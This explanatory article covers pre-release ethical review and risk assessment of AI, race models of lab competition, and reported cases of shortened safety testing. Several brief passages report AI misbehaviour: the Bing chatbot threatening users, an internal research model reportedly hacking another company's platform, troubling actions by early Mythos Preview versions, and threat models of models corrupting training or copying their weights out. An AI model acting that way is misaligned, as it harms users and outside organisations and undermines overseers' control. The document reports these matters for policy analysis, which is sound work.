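# Ethical review and risk assessment of AI before release, under competition between technology companies

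## What are ethical review and risk assessment?

Ethical review and risk assessment are two checks that a company can make on an AI model or product, usually before releasing it. In an ethical review, the company judges whether the product should go ahead, considering whom it could harm or wrong. In a risk assessment, it identifies what could go wrong, estimates how likely and how severe that would be, and decides whether the risk is acceptable. Release means making the model or product available outside the company. Deployment includes release, but also covers a company's own use of a model that it has not released (internal deployment).

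Most of the debate concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. The best-known American developers are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; and Google, whose laboratory Google DeepMind makes Gemini. Meta, Amazon and Microsoft also build models, as do DeepSeek and Alibaba in China and Mistral in France. Developers release new models every few months. Anthropic published *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* on 9 November 2026, ten weeks after releasing version 5.1. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra less than two months after the general release of GPT-5.6, according to Thurrott's *OpenAI Releases New GPT-6 Astra Frontier Model*.

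*Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (AP-NORC, 2026), published on 8 October, reports a poll of 2,140 US adults conducted in late September by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC. Sixty-four percent said that AI in the United States is developing too fast, 8% said too slowly, and a quarter thought the speed about right. Majorities of both parties chose "too fast" (76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans). The margin of error was 2.9 points. These answers don't show how much testing people would want before a release or how long they would wait for it.

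### From training to release

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) divides AI development into six stages, which overlap in practice. Developers first collect and clean data. In pre-training, which takes weeks or months, they train the model on enormous quantities of that data so that it learns general patterns of language and knowledge. Post-training then shapes the model's behaviour, for instance by rewarding good answers. In the integration stage, engineers turn the model into a usable system by adding a chat window, web access and filters. The last two stages are deployment and release, then monitoring and updates.

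Ethical questions come up before training starts. Somebody has to decide whose writing and personal data go into the training set, and how to treat the workers who label examples and rate answers. Tests for danger can't be run until there is a model.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusually strong hacking skills, gives enough dates to trace the model's review. During training, Anthropic saved successive versions of the model, including a "helpful only" version that lets testers see what it can do without safeguards. Early signs of the model's ability worried the company enough that, for the first time, it spent 24 hours reviewing a model's alignment, meaning whether the model behaves as its developers intend, before allowing wide use by its own staff. The company wanted some assurance that the model would not damage Anthropic's internal systems.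 The model passed, and internal use began on 24 February 2026.

Anthropic based its risk assessment partly on tests by its own staff and by outside groups, including government organisations. It found that the model could discover and exploit flaws in major operating systems and web browsers that the software's makers did not know about. Both defenders and attackers want that ability. On 7 April Anthropic announced that it would give the model only to a limited set of partner organisations that maintain important software, and only for cybersecurity work. Deciding who should have the model was as much an ethical question as a technical one, and Anthropic used the test results to help answer it.

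Anthropic never put Mythos Preview on general sale, and full release came with its successors. In June, the company announced Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 as one underlying model under two names, and it has kept to that pattern since. Everyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards in biology and cybersecurity, while organisations working in those fields can apply for Mythos, which has fewer safeguards.

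Testing can continue after release. In its system card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI said it would keep running automated attacks against the model's safeguards while customers were using it, and would reproduce and fix any weakness that people reported.

### One chatbot, two verdicts

Suppose a company builds a medical chatbot. People describe their symptoms, and it tells them to go to hospital, see a doctor this week, or wait.

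The risk assessors begin with an evaluation, a test that measures what a model can do or tends to do. They run 50,000 simulated conversations, have doctors grade the answers, and find five that are dangerous, such as telling someone with the signs of a heart attack to rest. They then try red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make the system fail or cause harm. One tester describes a stroke in slang. Another poses as a pharmacist and asks how much of a drug would kill someone. Unlike a fixed test, red-teamers can adapt to the system, but their results depend heavily on who they are and how much access they have. Bengio and colleagues warn that the risk may still be high even when testers find no problem.

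The company responds with safeguards, measures that reduce risk. It trains the chatbot to refuse questions about lethal doses and adds a filter that shows the emergency number whenever a user mentions chest pain. The assessors then repeat the 50,000 conversations and find one dangerous answer. The risk that remains after the safeguards is called the residual risk. The company compares this risk with the error rate of the telephone advice lines that patients use now, finds the chatbot safer, and approves it. It describes the tests, results and safeguards in a system card, the report that a developer publishes with a model.

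The ethical reviewers ask who is buying the same chatbot. The customer is a health insurer that plans to pass the conversations to the department that sets premiums. It also plans to withdraw telephone advice from patients on its cheapest plan, leaving them with only the chatbot. The insurer would wrong its patients even if the chatbot answered every question correctly, so another 50,000 simulated conversations would not reveal the problem. The reviewers reject the sale, or allow it on condition that the conversations stay private and patients can still reach a person.

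A charity might instead offer the chatbot for free, with proper consent, in villages that have no doctor. The ethical case would be good, but the chatbot might fail the risk assessment because AI systems tend to do worse in languages that appear rarely in their training data.

The two checks overlap. A risk assessor can list loss of privacy as a harm and rate it like any other. Many organisations put both sets of questions into an impact assessment, a structured document in which a team records a system's purpose, the people it affects, the possible harms and the countermeasures. Still, it matters which question a company is set up to ask. Ethics boards and review panels, where they exist, may consider any use of a product, whereas a frontier developer's safety framework (its published policy on severe risks) mostly concerns catastrophes such as biological weapons and large cyberattacks.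 Most such frameworks would not cover the insurer's plan.

A real system card is much longer than the chatbot's would be. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 runs to more than 200 pages and covers topics including chemical and biological risk, hacking, responses to harmful requests, political bias and the model's possible welfare. It includes unflattering results, such as the model giving undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models did. But developers write their own system cards, and Anthropic ran most of the evaluations in this one.

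### Probability times severity

Risk combines the probability of a harm with its severity. The simplest way to combine them is to multiply:

$$\text{expected harm} = \text{probability} \times \text{severity}$$

Where several things could go wrong, an assessor works out the product for each and adds them up.

Expected harm is easy to calculate for the chatbot. Before the safeguards were added, it gave five dangerous answers in 50,000 conversations, or one in 10,000. If patients hold a million conversations with it in a year, the company should expect about 100 dangerous answers. If one in ten of those leads to a serious injury, the expected harm is ten serious injuries a year. The safeguards lower the rate to one dangerous answer in 50,000 conversations, which means 20 dangerous answers and two serious injuries a year. The company can weigh those two injuries against the ones the chatbot prevents,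 and decide whether another safeguard is worth its cost.

There is no count of past cases from which to estimate the risk that a frontier model could help somebody make a biological weapon, so assessors have to guess. Suppose one assessor puts the chance at one in a million per year and the toll at a thousand deaths, which gives an expected harm of 0.001 deaths a year. Another guesses one in a thousand and a million deaths, which gives 1,000 deaths a year. Both did the arithmetic correctly, but their results differ by a factor of a million because they started from different guesses.

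More testing gives only limited reassurance. If 1,000 test conversations produce no dangerous answer, the true rate could still be about three in 1,000, or 3,000 dangerous answers in a million conversations. A chatbot with that rate would pass such a test one time in twenty. The calculation also assumes that the test conversations resemble what real users will type, which is doubtful for a general-purpose model. For the weapon, the probability depends on three steps: somebody has to want to make it, get real help from the model despite the safeguards, and then succeed in the laboratory. Evaluations mainly provide evidence about the second step.

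A risk assessment can also miss harms that nobody thought to list. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) makes this point about safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe. Safety cases cannot rule out unknown risks, so relying on them may create a false sense of safety about failures that are severe and hard to predict.

Companies therefore tend to state catastrophic risks in words. In the card for Mythos Preview, Anthropic called the catastrophic risk from known types of chemical and biological weapons "very low but not negligible". By the start of September it had raised its rating of the catastrophic risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low" because recent incidents had made it less certain, a reason it had already discussed in an August risk report. So the rating reflects both how likely the company thinks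 a disaster is and how sure it is, and an outsider cannot easily separate the two.

Developers can act on a risk without knowing how likely it is. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make weapons. Someone still has to judge how much risk is acceptable, and Bengio and colleagues found no established way to validate a developer's judgement of this before a release.

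### Why the check comes at release

Scale is one reason to put the main check just before release. In a pilot of 500 conversations, the chatbot without its safeguards would most likely give no dangerous answers, but in the first year after release it would give about 100. The error rate is the same, but far more people use the chatbot after release, and they will ask things that no tester imagined.

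Some releases also can't be undone. If the chatbot runs on the company's own servers, the company can correct it overnight or switch it off. But some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an answer, so that anybody can download and run it. Websites can take down their copies, but copies on private computers remain, and people with the right skills can strip out the safeguards by training the model further. Because the developer can't recall an open-weight model, any review that might lead it to withhold the model has to happen before release.

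Developers can choose from many levels of access between full secrecy and a free download, and they use these to learn about a model while few people have it. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that OpenAI first gave GPT-6 Astra to a limited set of organisations and promised it to paying ChatGPT customers within days. In June, OpenAI had first released GPT-5.6 to a small group of trusted partners at the US government's request.

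Internal deployment weakens the assumption behind all this reasoning, that a model can do little damage before outsiders get it. Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, point out that companies use their most advanced models themselves for weeks or months before a possible release (six weeks for Mythos Preview). Few people use the model at this stage, but it may have access to the company's code, training infrastructure and security controls, and some staff use versions without safeguards. A misbehaving model, or an employee misusing one, could corrupt the training of later models. Either could also copy the weights outside the company, which would be as hard to reverse as publishing them.

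A model can also cause harm outside the company at this stage. In August 2026, OpenAI said that one of its internal research models had hacked another AI company's platform, according to Thurrott.

Outsiders see very little of this period. After a release, users and journalists find faults, and the company often fixes them. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, note that internal use produces no such public signals. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) adds that policymakers are poorly equipped to measure the risks, let alone govern them. Some models may never be released, in which case a check tied to release would never happen.

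Anthropic's 24-hour review of Mythos Preview was an attempt to check the model earlier, but it did not catch everything. After staff had been using the model, Anthropic reported problems in its own safety processes and a few troubling actions by early internal versions.

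## Why would competition make companies cut safety work?

Testing a model before release takes staff, computing power and weeks of work. A company that tests while a rival does not may reach the market second, and it could lose many sales if customers mostly stay with whoever came first. A disaster would harm the company too, but most of the damage would fall on other people. So each company has a reason to test less than it would without competitors, even when its managers judge the danger correctly and would gladly test for longer if everyone else did.

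People inside the companies make this argument. Fortune (2026) reported that in July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI laboratories asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development, in case that becomes necessary. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. By September, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), executives and researchers were urging governments and rivals to impose restraint on the whole field because they did not think they could safely slow down alone. They clearly feel competitive pressure, but it is harder to say how much safety a company would give up because of it. Most of the work on that question consists of mathematical models.

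### A race between teams

Much of the later work builds on the model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), in which $n$ teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability $c$ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and $\mu$. Each team chooses a safety level $s$ between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest $c - s$ wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability $1 - s$ and otherwise works.

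A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at $1 - e$, where $e$ is the enmity between teams. At $e = 0$ a team doesn't care who wins, and at $e = 1$ it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The range $\mu$ determines how much cutting corners can achieve. If $\mu$ is large, differences in skill usually decide who wins, whatever precautions the teams take.

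In the simplest case, no team knows any team's capability, even its own. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the position of AI researchers, who know what resources they have but not how hard the problem is. Since all the teams are in the same position, we look for a single safety level that no team would want to leave while the others keep to it (a Nash equilibrium). To find it, we can suppose that one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount $\varepsilon$.

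Its chance of winning rises by $\varepsilon/\mu$. A win is worth $s$ to the team on average, and a rival's win is worth $s(1-e)$, so each extra win brings a gain of $se$. But the team would have won one race in $n$ anyway, and in those races its AI is now more likely to fail, which costs $\varepsilon/n$. The team stops cutting when the gain equals the cost:

$$\frac{\varepsilon\, s e}{\mu} = \frac{\varepsilon}{n}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad s = \frac{\mu}{ne}$$

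If the formula gives more than 1, the teams choose complete safety.

With $\mu = e = 1$, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5 and five teams choose 0.2. If one of the five lowers its safety by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by 0.01. Each extra win is worth 0.2, so it gains 0.002. It also loses 0.01 in the fifth of races that it would have won anyway, and this loss of 0.002 cancels the gain. These safety levels match the disaster probability that Armstrong and colleagues derive, $1 - \mu/(ne)$, which is 50% for two teams and 80% for five.

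All five teams end up worse off than if they had all chosen complete safety. With complete safety, each would have a one-in-five chance of a success worth 1, or 0.2 on average, but in equilibrium each gets 0.04. Yet a team that returned to complete safety on its own would win only about one race in 16,000. Reducing enmity helps a great deal. At $e = 0.5$, teams choose complete safety in a two-team race and a safety level of 0.4 in a five-team race.

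Disaster becomes more likely if teams learn their capabilities before choosing how much safety work to do. With $\mu = e = 1$, its probability rises to 67% for two teams and 83% for five, whether each team knows only its own capability or everyone's. When everyone's capability is public, the leading team can do only as much safety work as its lead allows, and leads are often small.

Nobody knows the values of $\mu$ or $e$ for Google and OpenAI, so the percentages mean little outside the model. The more useful finding is that safety falls as the number of teams or the enmity between them rises. Even this depends on the assumptions that the race happens once, that there are no customers, courts or regulators, and that precautions only slow a team down.

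### When cooperation becomes rational

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) brings customers and courts back into the analysis. All three researchers worked at OpenAI at the time. The paper describes a race to the bottom on safety as a collective action problem, where everyone would be better off if all cooperated, but each expects to do better by defecting. Cooperating here means maintaining an acceptable level of safety work, and companies that do so can still compete on everything else.

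Whether it is rational for a company to cooperate depends on what it expects of its rival. Let $p$ be the probability it gives to the rival being careful. Its payoff is $a$ if both are careful, $b$ if it alone is careful, $t$ if it alone cuts corners and $d$ if both do. It should be careful when

$$p\,a + (1-p)\,b \;>\; p\,t + (1-p)\,d$$

With payoffs of $a = 4$, $b = 0$, $t = 5$ and $d = 2$, the condition becomes $4p > 3p + 2$. No probability satisfies this, so both companies cut corners and get 2 each, when they would have got 4 each by being careful. If a court takes 1.5 from any company that cuts corners, the condition becomes $4p > 3p + 0.5$, and being careful is rational for a company that thinks its rival will probably be careful too. The penalty alone doesn't guarantee that the companies will be careful, because they also need some trust in each other.

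Askell and colleagues list five factors that favour cooperation, each corresponding to a term in the inequality. Trust raises $p$. The other four are a larger shared gain when everyone is careful, a smaller loss for a company that is careful alone, a smaller gain from cheating, and a worse outcome when everyone cuts corners. Repetition also helps, because a company that expects to meet the same rivals again has reason to protect its reputation and avoid retaliation.

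Drug companies also benefit from reaching the market early, but they don't generally race to the bottom on safety. Askell and colleagues think the most likely reason is that regulation, liability and market forces already make them bear more of the cost of unsafe products. Industries can also partly regulate themselves, with mixed results. American nuclear operators inspect one another through the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which experts generally rate above the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme. This may be because the institute has an agreement with a government regulator that can impose real sanctions.

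Competition law limits the agreements companies can make with each other. It exists partly to stop rivals from colluding in ways that harm customers, such as fixing prices, and Askell and colleagues accept that even joint safety research has to comply with it. An agreement to share a method for detecting dangerous behaviour seems fairly easy to defend. An agreement among all the leading companies to hold back their next models for six months is harder to defend, because customers would have to wait for a better product.

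In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), the economist Li Gan discusses how competition law might apply to companies that agree to slow their research. US Department of Justice guidance weighs the benefits and harms of qualifying joint ventures and standard-setting case by case, without banning them outright. Gan thinks there are reasons to treat limits on the pace of research differently from agreements on prices or output, but does not claim to have shown that an exemption from competition law would be harmless. It is unclear how a court would treat a joint slowdown.

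### More firms and a shared danger

In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, a team gives up speed for safety, but neither uses up resources. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, study firms that must divide scarce resources between the two as they race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. In this model, adding competitors, which competition policy usually favours, increases the danger: when the same pool of resources is spread over more firms, more of it goes into speed, and the resulting AGI is more likely to be catastrophic.

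In the model, a firm can expect to gain from achieving AGI only if the number of firms is below a critical level. Firms keep racing above that level, even though achieving AGI then has a negative expected value for them. Dziuda explains in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a firm that stays out will still suffer from any catastrophe its rivals cause, so it may as well take part and hope to win. Giving each firm more resources always speeds up AGI, but when there are few firms it can also make the outcome safer, because they then have enough to work on both speed and safety.

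*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that a danger that threatens everyone need not make rivals careful. If a catastrophe would harm a company equally whoever caused it, that harm cancels out when the company compares going first with waiting, leaving only the fear of losing to a rival.

That reasoning works only if a company's restraint doesn't affect what its rival does next. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models a rival that can respond. In the model, two firms choose at every moment how fast to develop, from a standstill to full speed, while safety knowledge advances at a fixed rate slower than full speed. There is no danger as long as the more advanced firm stays within what safety knowledge can handle. Once it goes further, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. Racing means developing at full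 speed, and pacing means keeping level with safety knowledge.

Whether firms race or pace depends on the size of the hazard. Let $g$ be the speed of safety knowledge as a fraction of full speed, $\alpha$ the rate at which a firm's profit grows with its own capability, and $\beta$ the rate at which it falls with its rival's. When both firms race, their profits grow faster by $(1-g)(\alpha-\beta)$ than when both pace, meaning that they advance only as fast as safety knowledge. If the hazard is smaller than this difference, lasting restraint is impossible. A leading firm that slows down alone gives up $(1-g)\alpha$ of growth. If the hazard is larger than this loss, racing regardless is no longer an equilibrium. Between these two thresholds, firms may race or pace, depending on what each expects of the other.

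In one of their examples, $\alpha = 2$, $\beta = 1$, $g = 0.5$ and the hazard is 0.9, which lies between the thresholds of 0.5 and 1. Both firms would be better off pacing. But if the rival will race no matter what, the leader earns 0.3448 (relative to its initial profits) by racing at once and 0.3396 by letting the rival catch up first. That small difference is enough to keep the race going.

In this model, restraint is possible only when the danger is large. This is somewhat reassuring about dangers that could end the whole industry, but less so about ordinary harms, such as a chatbot giving bad medical advice in a language its developer hardly tested, because those harms would not end any company's profits.

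Fudenberg and Koh also consider firms that can hide what they have built until they deploy it. A longer delay between building and deployment lets a cheating firm gain a bigger lead before its rival notices, and makes restraint harder to sustain at intermediate levels of danger. One remedy they suggest is an embedded evaluator, an outsider who works inside the company with access similar to an employee's.

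This seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues, who found that knowledge makes a race more dangerous. But in their model teams choose only once, so a team that learns it has a close rival can respond only by cutting safety. Firms that choose repeatedly can use the same information to catch a rival cheating, and the fear of being caught deters both from doing so. AI companies release models every few months and watch each other closely, so the model with repeated choices looks closer to their situation.

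### Eighteen months or sixty-nine

Gan tries to quantify the race with a model of a "takeoff period", which starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each of three labs decides what share of its computing power to devote to making its models more capable. Reaching the end of the period earlier improves a lab's odds of winning commercial leadership, but a catastrophe at any lab destroys what all of them have at stake. A common rule would set the same share for every lab, at the level that maximises their joint payoff.

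| Case in Gan's model | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of takeoff period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Two labs racing | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Common rule, delay of at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Common rule, no limit on delay | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

In Gan's model, slower development is safer because safety knowledge has more time to build up. Gan calculates how much a month's delay would have to reduce the cumulative hazard (the monthly risks added up) before a lab accepted it. Under the common rule, the reduction has to be only 0.0025, to make up for profits arriving a month later. A racing lab requires about 0.083, some 33 times as much. Most of the difference, 0.075, arises because a lab that waits a month improves its rivals' odds of winning the prize. Another 0.005 arises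 because each of the three labs counts only a third of the danger it creates.

The figure of 18 months is an assumption. Gan took it, the 75% probability of catastrophe and the number of companies from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumed that computing power doubles every six months, that the prize makes up half of what the labs stand to gain, and that racing labs spend half their computing power on research. Gan then adjusted the strength of the contest until the racing labs in the model chose to spend that half. The model therefore shows how much the contest would have to matter to labs for them to race this fast, but it can't show that competition makes them do so.

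The model's 69-month result is extreme, because a lab that spends 0.06% of its computing power on capability research has nearly stopped doing it. The labs in the model also lose no revenue or customers by waiting, because sales during the takeoff period don't count towards their payoffs.

The results also depend on how dangerous the race is. If the probability of catastrophe at full speed is 25%, a common rule lowers it to 3.8%, a much smaller gain. If the full-speed probability is below about 12%, labs don't race at the assumed pace, however strong the contest. Gan cites surveys of AI researchers with median estimates of 5 to 10%, but expects the probability in a full-speed race to be higher than these general estimates.

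One lab's restraint achieves little in this model. If a single lab nearly stops research, as it would under the common rule, the other two reduce their research share only from 50% to 35%, because they are still competing with each other for the prize. The probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, about a quarter of the reduction under the common rule. Most of that fall comes from the careful lab no longer adding its share of the danger. If the other two had not reacted, the probability would still have fallen to about 61%.

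Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that a firm that can credibly commit to caution should lead its rivals to slow down as well. In Gan's model, rivals slow down when the prize is large compared with what a lab keeps whether or not it wins, and speed up when the prize is small, at least for modest amounts of restraint. Gan's baseline case lies exactly on the boundary between these two responses. Neither model has been fitted to the behaviour of real companies, so we can't use them to predict how rivals would respond.

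Gan applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on safety controls and audits that six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026. The Accord doesn't limit speed, so each lab gains as much as before by going faster. Audits might still push labs to do more safety work. In the model, if every lab raised the share of its computing power spent on safety from 5% to 25%, the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75% to about 54%. But the labs would also raise their research share from 50% to 75%, leaving no computing power for customers. A real company is unlikely to do that, so the example probably exaggerates how much labs would offset better safety work by racing harder. The model also doesn't account for how well audits catch problems.

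### An experiment with paired players

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had people play the race for money. They paired participants recruited online, and each player acted as a company developing a technology. In every round both players chose Safe, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more right away. After the fifth round, each further round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player in front at the end won 100 units, and the two split the prize if they were level.

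A player who won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the game. The probability of a setback grew with the share of rounds in which that player had chosen Unsafe, and for someone who always chose Unsafe it reached 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. In the 60% and 90% groups, players had good reason to both choose Safe. In a game of average length, two players who always chose Safe would get about 59 units each, while two who always chose Unsafe could expect roughly 27 each in the 60% group and 7 each in the 90% group.

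The researchers had registered two predictions in advance, and the data supported neither. Players in the 90% group chose Unsafe no less often than those in the 60% group, and players' scores on a separate test of risk appetite did not predict their choices.

Fernández Domingos and Han then looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 participants. The clearest was that when two players were level and one had just chosen Safe, that player's odds of switching to Unsafe were nearly twice as high if the rival had just chosen Unsafe. Falling behind also went with more Unsafe choices, but this evidence is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen Safe, the effect of position was just significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not in another (p = 0.113). Among players who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe rival, the estimated effect was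 slightly in the opposite direction.

The researchers found these patterns after their predictions had failed, so a new experiment would need to confirm them. A more basic limit is that every player had a rival, which leaves no group without competition for comparison. A setback also hurt only the player who took the risk, whereas the argument about AI companies is largely about harm to others. The experiment does suggest that people copy a rival's risky choice, as one would expect from the race models, but the participants came from an online panel and were not executives with lawyers, boards and customers.

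### Reasons to expect more safety

Amodei argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that competition can also improve safety, in what he calls a "Race to the Top". One company publishes its safety techniques so that others can adopt them, and its responsible practices attract good staff. He says that he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic, and that once a few have done so, those companies almost always take more interest in the practice. Customers and the press sometimes have a similar effect.

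In the terms of the first model, Amodei says that $s$ can raise $c$, because a careful company hires better researchers and so becomes more capable. If that effect were strong enough, there would be no trade-off. His evidence is his own experience of recruiting, and he has an obvious interest in the conclusion. He also grants that commercial pressure towards a race to the bottom is "very real", and that Anthropic has more influence when it leads but also speeds up the whole field. The same essay asks for laws on testing and on the pace of development, so he evidently doesn't expect good examples to be enough.

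Critics are suspicious of AI companies' requests for regulation. *Anthropic Armageddon*, an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, argues that the regulation Amodei wants would entrench his company and undermine its competitors. Bueno de Mesquita argues instead that firms ask for rules because common limits relieve each of them of the pressure to give up safety to keep pace. Both explanations can be true, since a rule that slowed every company equally would also preserve the leader's lead.

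Customers give companies a more ordinary reason to be careful. A business that relies on an AI system may pay more for a reliable one or leave after a bad failure. Askell and colleagues add the fear of lawsuits, regulation and a damaged reputation, which should matter most to companies that plan to last. These pressures work best when buyers can see how safe a product is and suffer the harm themselves. A hospital can count a chatbot's mistakes, but it can't easily tell whether the underlying model would help someone make a biological weapon, and the weapon's victims would mostly not be customers. Liability is also a weaker deterrent against harm on that scale, because no court can collect more than a company and its insurers are able to pay. Competition for customers may therefore improve everyday reliability but do little about the rare catastrophes that safety frameworks are supposed to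 prevent.

Being first may not be worth so much, because companies that arrive later can learn from the leader's research, see what customers want and wait for the law to become clearer. Askell and colleagues cite work arguing that these advantages often outweigh those of going first, and they present their own account as an analysis of the more pessimistic cases. AI development may also have no finish line. If so, a company that loses a month can try to recover it with the next model, though it still has an incentive to keep up if its competitors are close.

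Finally, the companies in these models mostly care only about profit or winning. Askell and colleagues don't believe this of real companies, whose staff often care what their products do, and they warn that treating companies this way can help make it true. Companies do sometimes pause their work. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that a security breach involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, had forced OpenAI to pause model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). But a pause after a breach is easier to justify to investors than a delay over a danger that nobody has yet seen.

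## Has competition shortened testing before release?

If the race models describe real companies, testing should have become shorter or less thorough as competition grew. The public record partly supports this. OpenAI gave some testers far less time in 2024 and 2025 than in 2023, and one of its employees admitted that a launch date had compressed the testing of a major model. There is much less evidence about other developers, and there were both hurried tests and postponed releases in 2026.

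The strongest evidence comes from companies' own documents and named witnesses, especially when it includes embarrassing admissions. Anonymous accounts are harder to check, although staff who fear retaliation may have no other way to speak. Release dates are public and exact, but outsiders rarely know when testing began, so they usually can't work out how long it took.

### Bing and Bard

Microsoft opened its Bing chatbot, which ran on an OpenAI model, to a limited public preview on 7 February 2023. Within days the chatbot had threatened some users and declared its love for a New York Times journalist, and Microsoft capped conversations at five questions each. *Turmoil at OpenAI Points to Dangers of Testing Generative Artificial Intelligence*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, quotes Yusuf Mehdi, a Microsoft vice-president, defending public testing to Axios that month: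 "You can't build the perfect product in a lab." Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, told The Verge that he wanted people to know Microsoft had made Google "dance". Neither man said how long Microsoft had tested Bing, or how long it would have tested without a rival.

Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, the day before Microsoft's event and opened it to the public on 21 March. Bloomberg reported in April, from internal documents and interviews with current and former employees, that one worker had called Bard a "pathological liar". It also reported that Jen Gennai, who led Google's responsible innovation team, had overruled a risk evaluation in which her staff said Bard was not ready. Gennai replied that she had added to the reviewers' list of risks and passed it to senior leaders, who chose a limited, experimental launch. The reviewers therefore had time to reach a verdict, and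 any harm from competition was in how managers responded to it.

### One week for GPT-4o

The best-documented case of hurried testing is GPT-4o, which OpenAI launched in May 2024. In a Washington Post report that the Sun Journal reprinted that July, three people familiar with the matter said safety staff had felt pressed to rush a new set of tests for catastrophic risks to meet the launch date. OpenAI had invited employees to a launch party before those tests began, and the testers completed them in one week.

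A member of OpenAI's preparedness team, which ran the tests, confirmed that the testing took a week. He spoke anonymously but was defending the company, which makes his admissions more credible. He said a week was enough to finish the tests, but the timing had been "squeezed" and the team had said afterwards, "Let's not do it again."

He also described extensive preparation. In April, he and the company's leaders had agreed to launch an earlier, already tested version if the results were alarming. His team rehearsed the tests for weeks and lined up human evaluators in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. It warned the Safety Advisory Group, the internal board that reviews such results, to expect little time to analyse them. That warning is the most worrying detail, because a board that gets its evidence just before a fixed launch date has little chance to ask for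 more.

OpenAI spokesperson Lindsey Held said the company "didn't cut corners" but acknowledged that the GPT-4o launch had been stressful. In a safety update that year, OpenAI said more than 70 outside experts had helped assess the model's risks. The one-week figure therefore covers only the preparedness tests.

Two former employees criticised the company under their own names. Jan Leike, who had co-led a team working on how to control very advanced AI, resigned days after the launch and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". William Saunders said that safety work had been "rushed and not very solid" in order to meet a shipping date, but he was describing earlier products, since he had left in February.

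OpenAI may have deliberately chosen to present GPT-4o on 13 May, the day before Google's annual developer conference, but none of this proves that a competitor's plans determined the date. Companies also choose launch dates to suit customers, investors and their own events.

### From months to days

The Financial Times made the broadest claim about testing time in *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* (11 April 2025). Eight people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that staff and outside groups had recently had only days for their evaluations, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025), a summary on Investing.com. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push* reports that testers had six months for GPT-4 and quotes a current tester who called the change reckless. OpenAI told the Financial Times that automation had made its evaluations more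 efficient and that it had tested its models thoroughly for catastrophic risks.

One outside evaluator partly supported the complaint on the record. METR, a non-profit organisation that measures what AI models can do, tested OpenAI's o3 before its release that month. TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test* quotes METR as saying that it had worked "in a relatively short time", with only simple software around the model, and that more effort would probably have produced higher scores. The Decoder, however, reported that METR had three weeks. Both accounts can be true, because a developer can give one group three weeks and another a few days.

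OpenAI has the fullest public record of stated testing periods, but it is still thin:

| Model and release | Stated period | What the period covers | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | Six months or more | Testing and other safety work | OpenAI's own account |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | One week | Internal tests for catastrophic risks | OpenAI staff member, unnamed |
| o3, April 2025 | Less than a week | Access for some testers | Anonymous testers |
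| o3, April 2025 | Three weeks | METR's evaluation | Press account of METR's work |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | 27 days | Time from announced slowdown to first release | Dates of announcements |

*Lab Behavior & Industry*, an online overview of company conduct, compares GPT-4 with o3 and reports a reduction of more than 95% in testing time. That figure is misleading because GPT-4's six months included work to make the model safer, while o3's "less than a week" was the time some testers had for their evaluations. The table supports the more modest conclusion that some important tests of GPT-4o and o3 were very short.

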